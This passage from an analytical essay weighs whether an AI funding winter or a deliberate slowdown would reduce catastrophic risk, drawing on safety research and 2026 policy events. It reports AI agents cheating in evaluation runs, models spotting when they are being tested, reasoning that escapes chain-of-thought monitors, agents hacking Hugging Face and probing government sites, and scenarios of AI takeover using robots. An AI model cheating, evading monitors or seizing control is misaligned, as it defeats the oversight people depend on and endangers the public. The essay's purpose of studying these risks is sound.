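These gains are large, but they were measured on a test. Training on near-copies of the test scenarios improved the score without reducing misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In December, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A fall from 22% to 1% is therefore weak evidence of how far the risk of catastrophe has fallen.

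AI can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to fix, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model, then improved it. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Six experienced researchers averaged 20%, though they had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

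Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes another experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

The extra years from an AI winter would matter most for problems that have no benchmark, such as how to supervise AI whose work people cannot check, or how to find information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. Problems that an AI can fix in 60 hours do not need a ten-year winter. AI is also less reliable at helping with problems that have no benchmark. Claude's agents tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 runs, and cheating is harder to catch without an objective score.

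Some of these problems may need time more than money. AISafety.info's *Would a slowdown in AI capabilities development decrease existential risk?* cites Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks adding researchers may do little to speed up basic theory, because one person may need years or decades to develop a new idea. If he is right, a winter could help even though the field would shrink, as long as the right few people kept their jobs.

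Progress in safety research is also too uneven to count on a steady gain each year. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model, had its first big breakthrough in 2023. By 2024–25, methods that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real ones, and different teams were getting different results from the same AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

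In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire revived hopes for interpretability by estimating that about 90% of the neurons in one model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi considers this work important but doubts it means researchers will soon solve interpretability. A breakthrough might come during a short winter, or the winter might pass without one, as 2024 and 2025 did.

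Other researchers think the field has already done most of what is necessary. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, which reports the change, argues that some of the biggest problems remain unsolved. If Dalrymple is right, a delay is worth less because there is less risk to remove.

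### Studying AI without building more of it

Researchers could use a winter well only if existing models were worth studying. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Working on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei considers today's models far more valuable to study. On that view, a winter starting in 2027 would be much more useful than one starting in 2023.

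Much recent safety research has not needed a new frontier model. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were well behind Anthropic's best models by the time the study came out. Each training run in the study by Chen and colleagues took about half an hour on a single chip. Cammarata's 90% estimate comes from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also used open-weight models. They found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem only to hide it. Researchers could continue such work throughout a winter for a tiny fraction of the cost of training a new model, if they had funding for their salaries.

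However, results from today's models may not apply to much more capable ones. The agents' fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had practised on. Developers usually increase the training data along with the model, so a model 4.7 times larger takes about 22 times as much computing to train. During the boom, the computing used for training grew 10.5-fold a year, so a 22-fold increase represents a little over one year's progress, while dangerous AI might be several years' progress away.

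Newer models already cause problems that older ones did not. Many safety checks involve reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

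Behavioural tests are also becoming less reliable, because more capable models more easily notice that a scenario is artificial, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains. The tests still have some value, since models that did better on a test in one OpenAI study also tended to behave better in real use.

In one encouraging trend, Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fall as its models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If the scores reflect real behaviour, greater capability may not make alignment harder. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, cautions that models are also becoming more aware of evaluations, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

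A winter would give researchers time to improve their tools while models were not advancing, but they could practise on later systems only once development resumed. A sudden burst of progress could then deprive them of the time they needed to do so.

### The compute overhang argument

People who oppose pausing AI often argue that a pause would lead to such a burst. The argument has four steps:

1. A ban or a shortage of money stops developers from training larger models.
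2. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and researchers find better algorithms.
3. The ban ends, or investors return.
4. Developers quickly train a model far more capable than any before it, skipping the intermediate models they would otherwise have released.

The unused potential that builds up in the second step is called a compute overhang. Once developers used it, researchers would have little time to study each level of ability before the next arrived, and governments would have little time to react. AISafety.info's overview adds that limits on model size might push researchers towards better algorithms, which would make the burst of progress larger when the limits ended.

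AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good ones. The closest was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963, because the Second World War had diverted industry to other work. Meanwhile, engineers were developing jet engines for aircraft. Drivers began using them in 1963 and pushed the record up very quickly for two years, but it did not quite reach its old trend before progress stalled again.

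Progress in optical cables paused and then quickly returned to its trend, which looks more like an overhang, but the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cables needed three improvements at once. The overhang argument also sounds odd when applied to nuclear power. Advocates of lighter regulation hope that reactors could become ten times cheaper, as they were in the 1960s. If the overhang argument applied, they should expect reactors to become a million times cheaper, because that is where the 1960s trend was heading.

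AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented people move to other fields, and suppliers invest less in an input when a major customer stops buying it. The first reason applies only to bans, but the others apply at least as strongly to an AI winter, which is a loss of interest and money.

AI itself may be the best counterexample. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games. Vast amounts of digital text were also available for training. AI developers used both, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022.

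That overhang built up because gamers were paying for the chips, whereas most of the money now comes from AI data centres. Little computing capacity was idle in 2026 either. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were short of capacity and that the price of time on Nvidia chips had risen about 48% in recent months. Shortages persisted even though the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's calculation in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

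#### How large the jump could be

The size of the jump depends on what developers do during the winter. In the severe collapse described earlier, spending falls by half for five years while chips improve 1.4-fold a year. If developers keep training the best models they can afford, they use the better chips as these appear, and when budgets return to their old level, the next model gets only twice as much computing as the last. Even an eightfold jump would amount to less than a year's progress at the boom's pace.

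If nobody trained a large model for those five years, a dollar would buy 5.4 times as much computing by the end, and algorithms would be about 8 to 98 times as efficient, though researchers would have tried them only on small models. Restoring the old budget would then deliver roughly 1.6 to 2.7 years' progress in one step.

A strict ban on large training runs would resemble the second case, but a funding winter would usually resemble the first because companies with less money would still compete. The overhang argument is therefore a weaker objection to a winter than to a pause, though it would apply to a winter so deep that nobody could afford to train a large model. Most of the recovery after a winter would also have to wait for new data centres.

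A recent delay at Anthropic illustrates catching up on a small scale. The company postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, but its smaller experiments continue and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Lifland's group estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and thinks this figure is slightly too low.

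The group expects much more from a rule that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research. It estimates that this rule would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Likewise, a winter that stopped only the largest training runs might give people little extra time. A winter that also cut everyday research would give them more, and would leave developers fewer untried ideas to exploit afterwards.

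Poorer companies might also choose riskier methods. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make the model much more capable without a larger base model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text about equally well after their initial training, but o1 received far more reinforcement learning and scores 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Kaplan warns that limiting only initial training could make developers rely more on reinforcement learning, and a shortage of money for big training runs could do the same. Kaplan also warns that badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

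In a 2025 presentation for the World Bank, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the related argument that keeping AI out of most people's hands makes shocks to society "much more sudden when they do occur". This is a stronger objection to secrecy than to an AI winter, because companies would keep selling existing models during a winter, and schools, hospitals and security teams could keep adapting to them.

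### More robots by the time AI arrives

A delay could also create an overhang of robots. If humanoid shipments doubled every 14 months, as IDC's forecast implies, and AI arrived five years late, factories would be shipping about 20 times as many humanoids by then as they would have been had AI arrived on time. If each doubling took twice as long, they would be shipping about four times as many. If the winter also stopped robot makers from growing, there would be hardly any more robots when AI arrived than there would have been without the delay.

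Some robot makers, such as Figure, depend on the same investors as AI companies. An AI winter would probably hurt Figure badly. It raised $675 million in February 2024 from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and more than $1 billion in September 2025, at a valuation of $39 billion. It also has a $3.5 billion computing deal with the data centre company Nscale, according to Compute Forecast's *When Your AI Model Outgrows the Data Center You Built It In* (2026).

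Demand for conventional robots has followed the wider economy more closely than it has followed AI funding. Japanese factories installed them rapidly in the late 1980s, when the market for AI was collapsing. Worldwide sales of industrial robots fell by almost half in 2009, during the financial crisis, and recovered the next year. Toyota would pay for its 400,000 robots out of car sales. Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoid robots, and a slump on Wall Street might not affect these companies much unless it also reduced their exports or government support.

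But robots need good software before they can do most human jobs. If AI stopped improving, many of the extra humanoids might still be used only for entertainment, and a later AI would gain little by controlling them. During a long AI winter, the number of useful robots is therefore less likely to grow fast than the total number of robots.

#### Four combinations

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, expect robots to lag behind AI. They think AI will probably take over software research first, because that work is entirely virtual and developers need only about three months to train a new model. AI would take over chip design next. Robots that mine the materials and build the chip factories would come last, because that work is varied and new factories take years. An AI winter could change that order by slowing software more than machines.

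The four descriptions below and the judgement about which is most dangerous are inferences from the evidence on alignment, robots and human labour, not published forecasts.

| | Slow robotics | Fast robotics |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast AI** | AI becomes very capable while it still needs millions of workers. It could seize power or cause a disaster, but would lose its electricity and chips if it killed everyone. | AI can soon run industry without people, and researchers have had little time to make it safe. |
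| **Slow AI** | Researchers and governments have the most time, and people remain essential for longest. | People fill farms, factories and power stations with robots. A later AI could take control of them quickly. |

Rapid progress in both AI and robotics would be the most dangerous combination over the next twenty years. It would end AI's dependence on people while alignment methods are still unreliable, and it would leave the least time to correct mistakes. Rapid progress in AI with slow progress in robotics looks safer, but it may not last, because very capable AI could help companies build better robots and factories.

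Slow progress in AI combined with fast progress in robotics should worry people who want an AI winter. Vermeer and colleagues warn that one software update could turn millions of robots against their owners, and this would apply to whatever AI arrived later. In that case, a delay could lower the risk of a takeover but raise the risk of extinction.

As an illustration, suppose that an AI arriving in 2030 has a 20% chance of seizing control, and that if it does, there is a 30% chance that it can survive without people and kills them. The risk of extinction is 6%. Now suppose that the AI arrives ten years later. Good preparation has lowered the chance of a takeover to 12%, but robots have raised the chance that a takeover leads to extinction to 60%. The risk of extinction is now about 7%. The delay would reduce that risk only if the chance that a takeover leads to extinction stayed below 50%.

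This calculation exaggerates the difference in one respect. An AI that seized control in 2030 could keep people alive, have them build robots, and kill them ten years later. The number of robots when the AI arrives therefore matters mainly because it determines how long people have to regain control. If the AI still needed millions of workers during those ten years, they would have a real opportunity to resist by striking or sabotaging the machines, though this would not guarantee that anyone survived.

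### Who would be developing it

Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as dominating the frontier in 2026. Only a few months separate the leading American developers, and Anthropic puts its lead over the main Chinese companies at 6 to 12 months, according to the Romanian report *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI* (Dima, 2026). If a crash left only one strong American developer, that company could spend perhaps six months on safety work without losing first place, whereas today a rival might overtake it much sooner. But the lead over China may be shorter than Anthropic thinks, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public.

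The surviving companies might also race less. The research firm Gartner estimates that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites this estimate and argues that slower construction would let developers concentrate on useful applications. That would probably make AI safer if it meant fewer attempts to build the largest possible model. But a company close to bankruptcy might rush to release those applications.

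If governments funded AI after investors withdrew, military rivalry could replace commercial competition. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". A state project could also keep its accidents secret and shut out independent evaluators. But governments can negotiate with one another in ways that companies cannot. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

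A later arrival could favour a different country. Davidson and colleagues expect the United States to lead if better software alone can make AI progress very fast, with power concentrated among the owners of chips and algorithms. If progress also depends on robots building chip factories, they think countries such as China and the Gulf states would play a larger part, because they have strong industry and lighter regulation. Power would then be spread among more companies and countries, making it harder for one group to dominate the rest. However, more countries would have to sign a treaty.

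Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and the same objection applies to a winter confined to the United States. AISafety.info's overview gives the usual replies, which are that superintelligent AI could be lethal no matter who builds it, because nobody yet knows how to give it any particular set of values, and that China's developers rely heavily on American research. If they do, an American winter would slow them too.

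If they don't, an American winter would delay dangerous AI by little more than the time China needed to catch up, which Anthropic estimates at 6 to 12 months. It would also give the lead to China, which makes nearly all humanoid robots. A slowdown lasting many years would probably need China's agreement for the same reason, Lifland argues, and investors cannot negotiate that.

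## What each view implies for action

An AI winter might begin suddenly and end within a few years, so anyone who hopes to use one, or fears its effect on AI safety, has to prepare beforehand. If a winter is an opportunity, campaigners need draft laws and allies ready when it starts. If it weakens protection, safety groups need funding that would last through a crash and arguments that would still persuade people after one. If the main danger is automated industry, governments need to monitor the spread of robots and keep industry dependent on people, whatever happens to share prices.

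### Laws to have ready

Ellen's brief opening for restrictions would be of little use to campaigners if they still had to write a bill, but members of Congress have already written several. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would put binding duties on the largest AI developers (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). In July they introduced the Frontier Act. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Another bill would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their most advanced systems.

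Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026).

A bill written during a boom may work badly in a slump. The June draft covers companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. After a crash, a new company with hardly any revenue could buy a bankrupt rival's chips. If the price of computing fell from $2 per chip-hour to 20 cents, as in the earlier example, a $500 million training run would cost $50 million, and the draft would not cover the new company that paid for it. A second threshold, based on the computing power a developer uses, would cover such companies.

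The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. If it became law in 2027 and a crash followed soon after, states could do little to regulate development until 2030, and by then the opportunity might have passed.

Campaigners need allies in both parties, because a law that only one party supported would be vulnerable once investors returned. Such allies may already exist. In a survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

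### Money and arguments that can survive a crash

Since much of the money promised to AI safety is in AI shares, funders could move a few years' spending into bonds. The price of this precaution is the profit they give up if the shares keep rising. Suppose that AI shares gain 12% in an ordinary year and lose 50% in a crash, while bonds always gain 4%. Shares then beat bonds by 8 points in an ordinary year and trail them by 54 in a crash. The two are equally good when

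0.08 × (1 − p) = 0.54 × p

where p is the yearly chance of a crash. The answer is about 13%, so a funder who cares only about the expected sum should hold bonds if a crash seems likelier than that.

But a dollar might do more good after a crash, when other donors have stopped giving and good researchers are looking for work. If it does twice as much good, bonds are better whenever the chance of a crash is above 7%. If the crash also stops AI from advancing, and a dollar does only half as much good as before the crash, the threshold rises to 23%. Funders who expect AI to keep advancing through a crash therefore have the strongest reason to sell. The reserve matters most for groups that would be hard to rebuild, such as outside evaluators, whose staff could find other jobs within months.

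Advocates can similarly protect their credibility by relying on evidence that a crash would not undermine. Someone who tells a senator that AI is important because companies will spend a trillion dollars on it in 2027 will look foolish if the companies spend much less. A safer example is that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which will still be true if Nvidia's shares halve. This approach also has an advantage over Leicht's advice to keep quiet during a crash, because people who understand the danger could keep explaining it while politicians wrote new laws.

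Test results can mislead too. OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, according to Rodriguez (2026), the host of an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on slowing AI. Advocates should therefore explain how a test worked as well as what it found. They will also need new evidence during a winter, when companies short of cash may be reluctant to provide it. A legal duty to share test results would then be more useful than a promise made during a boom. In an October 2025 interview with Wilbin, Cotra called for early-warning systems and rules to make AI companies more transparent.

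### Slowing down on purpose

People who want more time do not have to wait for investors to lose interest. A deliberate slowdown differs from a winter in several ways:

| | Funding winter | Deliberate slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Who slows down | Companies that need investors; rich companies and governments can carry on | Companies that agree to it, or all those that a law or treaty covers |
| How long it lasts | Until investors return | Until a deadline passes, developers meet a safety standard, or politicians change their minds |
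| What slows down | Anything companies can no longer afford, including useful products | The most dangerous work, if the rules are well written |
| Safety research | Donors have less to give, and companies may cut it | Companies can still pay for it and can move staff into it |

American debate in 2026 has mostly been about pacing, a mild form of slowdown. Noah Smith's introduction to *should we pace ai self improvement* describes pacing as intentionally slowing the development of AI capabilities, which could leave time for precautions such as better alignment and tighter security around biology laboratories.

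#### The calls and pauses of 2026

OpenAI was the first to pause, stopping reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in August while engineers made its training systems more secure. Its agents had hacked Hugging Face the month before, and Astra was showing signs of critical hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, and that OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment research onto the secure systems. A pause can thus favour safety work in a way that a winter cannot. But ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) also mentions a report, which OpenAI denied, that the company had dissolved the team that assesses catastrophic risks.

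On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
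3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S.*

Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, and within hours paused training again. It expected to have to pause training repeatedly as AI develops, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week later.

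At the end of November, Amodei published a second essay proposing five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine it, and the government could block it. Evaluators would work inside each company. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, and would have to meet safety standards before making its models more capable.

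Anthropic has begun to follow some of this voluntarily. It is postponing its next flagship model, plans to move more than 100 technical staff to safety work, and will try a 14-day wait, according to 凤凰网's report *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026). Amodei would like the law to require a wait more than four times as long.

Google DeepMind has been more reluctant. In October its representatives told the British Parliament that it had made no unconditional commitment to pause and saw no need for one, though it would not release a model that failed its safety requirements. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said new Gemini models were coming out faster because AI had become better at improving itself, according to the same article.

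*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the second essay was poorly received outside Anthropic. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so official approval could make reckless development look safe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi says he thinks companies have given evaluators some access, but not all the access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

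The pauses so far have been much shorter than the delay an AI winter might cause. The longest pause of published length is Anthropic's, at six weeks or more, while a severe funding collapse might delay AI by around three years.

#### Why companies cannot slow down alone

Rodriguez explains that the pauses have been short because each week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. All the companies might prefer a slower race, but none wants to slow down first. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

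Pausing will set a company back further as AI does more of the research. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI could do three months' worth of research in that month, the company would fall three months behind, and the rival would also have better AI researchers for the next month. Rodriguez concludes that one set of rules has to apply to every company.

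The rules could take two forms. The first, safety checkpoints, would let a company develop a model freely until it reached a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to take down a power grid. The company would then have to prove that it could control the model before making it more capable. Checkpoints would delay AI only when there was a problem to fix. But they rely on tests that models can recognise, and they take effect only once a dangerous model exists and could be stolen. Testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

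The alternative is a speed limit, such as a cap on the computing power a company can use to train one model, which governments would raise slowly. It would apply before a model became dangerous, but better algorithms would get around part of it. On the growth rates used earlier, algorithms alone make effective compute grow threefold a year, against 10.5-fold in the boom. Even if governments froze computing completely, four years of progress would take

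4 × ln 10.5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 8.6 years.

That delay is longer than the one a severe funding collapse would cause, and companies would still have money for safety research. The delay would be shorter if AI sped up the search for better algorithms, which is why Amodei wants a separate limit on AI that improves AI.

#### Do these calls serve the companies?

In Vanguardia's *Crisis de gigantes en IA es ‘pura exageración y palabrería’* (2026), Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the 2008 housing crash, says there is nothing to slow down because language models are not AI and will never become artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He argues that a slowdown would protect established companies from competitors, which are advancing quickly, and would hide the fact that the established companies' growth is slowing anyway. He also says that companies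 planning to sell shares gain by calling their products dangerously good.

The first reason is the weakest. OpenAI's agents could already hack another company, so there is something to slow down even if language models never become that general. The last reason has some support, because OpenAI's revenue stopped growing that autumn. Tom's Guide gives the usual reply that Anthropic was warning about catastrophic risks years before it sold shares, and that a company can believe its warnings and also profit from them. OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026, because Altman thought it was the wrong moment while safety needed so much attention. Burry takes this delay as further evidence for his theory, but the theory is very hard to test if selling shares and delaying a sale both count as evidence of the same motive.

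Lobbying is a better test. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's second essay, but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Amodei now says that federal law should mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed, and that getting his principles passed into law will be one of his top priorities. Bullock doubts it, but promises to change his mind if Anthropic puts serious resources behind a strong bill. If Congress introduces one in 2027, Anthropic's response could settle the matter.

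Anthropic's motives matter more for deciding who should write the rules than for judging a slowdown, because they do not determine whether it would reduce the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and argues that the industry should not police itself. An agreement among competitors could keep cheaper rivals out of the market, and Financial Express warns that complicated rules could do the same by accident. The June draft's revenue threshold would spare small companies, so closing the loophole for cheap chips without burdening every start-up would require a high computing threshold.

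#### What governments would have to agree on

Britain wants to start with an international agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good.

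Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He admits the world cannot wait for the summit. If the forecasters who expect AI to take over its own development in 2027 are right, the compact might come too late.

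The compact's published aims include no limit on the speed of development and no penalties. Few people know what form the compact will take, and it will need approval from both the United States and China, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to bring rich countries together on financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Governments acted then because the damage was already obvious, and an AI crash would not give them the same reason to fear AI itself.

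Whether two rivals can agree to slow down depends on what each expects to gain by cheating. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of this from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In a simpler version, with invented numbers, a country that races while its rival pauses can expect to gain

u × [(1 − d)V − dC] − K

where u is the chance that very powerful AI is possible soon, V is the value of getting it first, d is the chance of losing control of it, C is the cost of doing so, and K is the cost of racing. Suppose that V is 100, C is 300, d is 10% and K is 20. If u is 80%, the country gains 28 by racing, so it races. If a winter persuades its leaders that u is only 30%, it loses 2 and has no reason to cheat.

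A winter could therefore make a treaty easier to sign, but the treaty would be fragile, because u would rise again when AI recovered. Greater fear of losing control is a better basis for a treaty. If C were 700, the country would lose 4 by racing even with u at 80%. This gives governments a reason to share evidence of accidents with their rivals, and to negotiate ways of detecting cheating while a winter makes everyone less keen to race.

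It is difficult to detect when an AI is training its own successor. The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing left out underground explosions because other countries could not reliably detect them. Satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a data centre used for this training looks the same as one used to answer users' questions. Inspectors would have to work inside, and neither China nor the United States has agreed to let the other's inspectors do that.

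### Using job losses to win a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred think only sudden job losses would unite workers behind a ban on research into powerful AI. They therefore suggest that AI safety advocates might temporarily support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as labour protections and a universal basic income. Once unemployment became alarming, other advocates would join trade unions in demanding the ban.

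They call the plan ethically dubious, but less so than allowing accidents in order to frighten people. Society usually permits companies to replace workers with machines, partly because almost everyone gains in the long run. They also admit that mass unemployment could help authoritarian politicians, raise the risk of war, and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. The plan might also fail if the public learned of it, because workers would probably not trust allies who had helped put them out of work.

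One objection is that AI could become dangerous before it takes many jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will not pay for more powerful models unless earlier ones make money, so widespread automation should come first. That reply is weaker now that AI companies increasingly use AI to do their own research, because AI can improve quickly this way without replacing workers elsewhere.

The plan also conflicts with the view that automated industry is the main danger. Workers can force a government to act because the economy needs them, and faster automation would reduce that power. If the ban failed, AI would depend on fewer people than before. Advocates could ally with unions, which is the useful half of the plan, without trying to speed up job losses. They would need to protect alignment research in negotiations, because Sterri and Skjelbred fear that a labour movement might ban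 that too.

### Keeping people necessary

If robots are the main danger, governments should find out how quickly AI is becoming able to operate without people. Cotra's proposal to regularly count the workers who keep AI running is the most direct. National statistics offices could add questions about this work to surveys of mines, power companies and chip factories. The count would be rough, since mined copper goes into many things besides data centres, but it should clearly show a steady fall from 30 million to 3 million.

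Two other proposals are similar but had different aims. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a register of advanced robots, mainly to help decide who is liable for accidents, but no register followed. It would have recorded how many robots there were and who owned them, but not whether they could repair a power station. The same year, Bill Gates suggested taxing a robot that takes a worker's job about as heavily as the worker. Such a tax would slow the replacement of people only while robots were slightly cheaper than people, and it would not preserve the jobs that AI depends on most.

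Some existing rules keep people in particular jobs. American regulations require a licensed operator at the controls of a running nuclear reactor, and the union contract for dockworkers on America's East and Gulf coasts bars fully automated terminals until 2030. Governments could write similar rules for power grids, chip factories and robot repair. An AI would have to do without people in all three to be self-sufficient, so any one rule that held would prevent this. If each rule had a 50% chance of lasting until 2046, and the chances were independent, the probability of all three failing by then would be 12.5%.

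The chances are not independent, however, because the same desire to save money would weaken every rule. The American nuclear regulator has already accepted a crew of three for a plant with up to twelve of NuScale's small reactors. Countries without such rules would also attract the factories. Chipmaking is the most promising place to start because so few companies can do it, though China is trying hard to build its own industry.

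A rule can also keep people present without keeping them in charge. An operator who presses whatever button the AI recommends offers little protection, and an AI that had seized power could force people to stay at work. Staff would need to know how to run the plant by hand, practice doing so regularly, and have the authority to switch the AI off.

The rules would be expensive if robots never became capable enough to matter. Governments could avoid most of the cost by passing them now but putting them into effect only when robot deliveries reached a threshold, such as half a million humanoids a year going to factories and warehouses. Manufacturers could update the software on robots already in use a few machines at a time, so that one bad update could not reach them all.

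### Resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), argue for making society more resilient to whatever AI does, which they consider the most neglected defence. They expect AI to transform the world, but only as fast as people and institutions change, and they think those will change slowly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate its own research, but do not assume that superintelligence would follow.

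Events in late 2026 support the case for stronger cyber defences. Burnham told Parliament that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies now plan to replace their vulnerable systems by mid-2027, years ahead of schedule. An AI slowdown would not remove the need for this work, because the mathematical flaws existed before AI found them.

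Better computer security, spare transformers and stores of food would help people survive and recover from an attack, but they would do much less to prevent extinction if an AI had taken permanent control and could spend decades finding survivors. These measures would also make a takeover harder, and a country that could still run its farms and power stations by hand would be more willing to switch off a dangerous AI.

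### Why prepare for a winter that may never come

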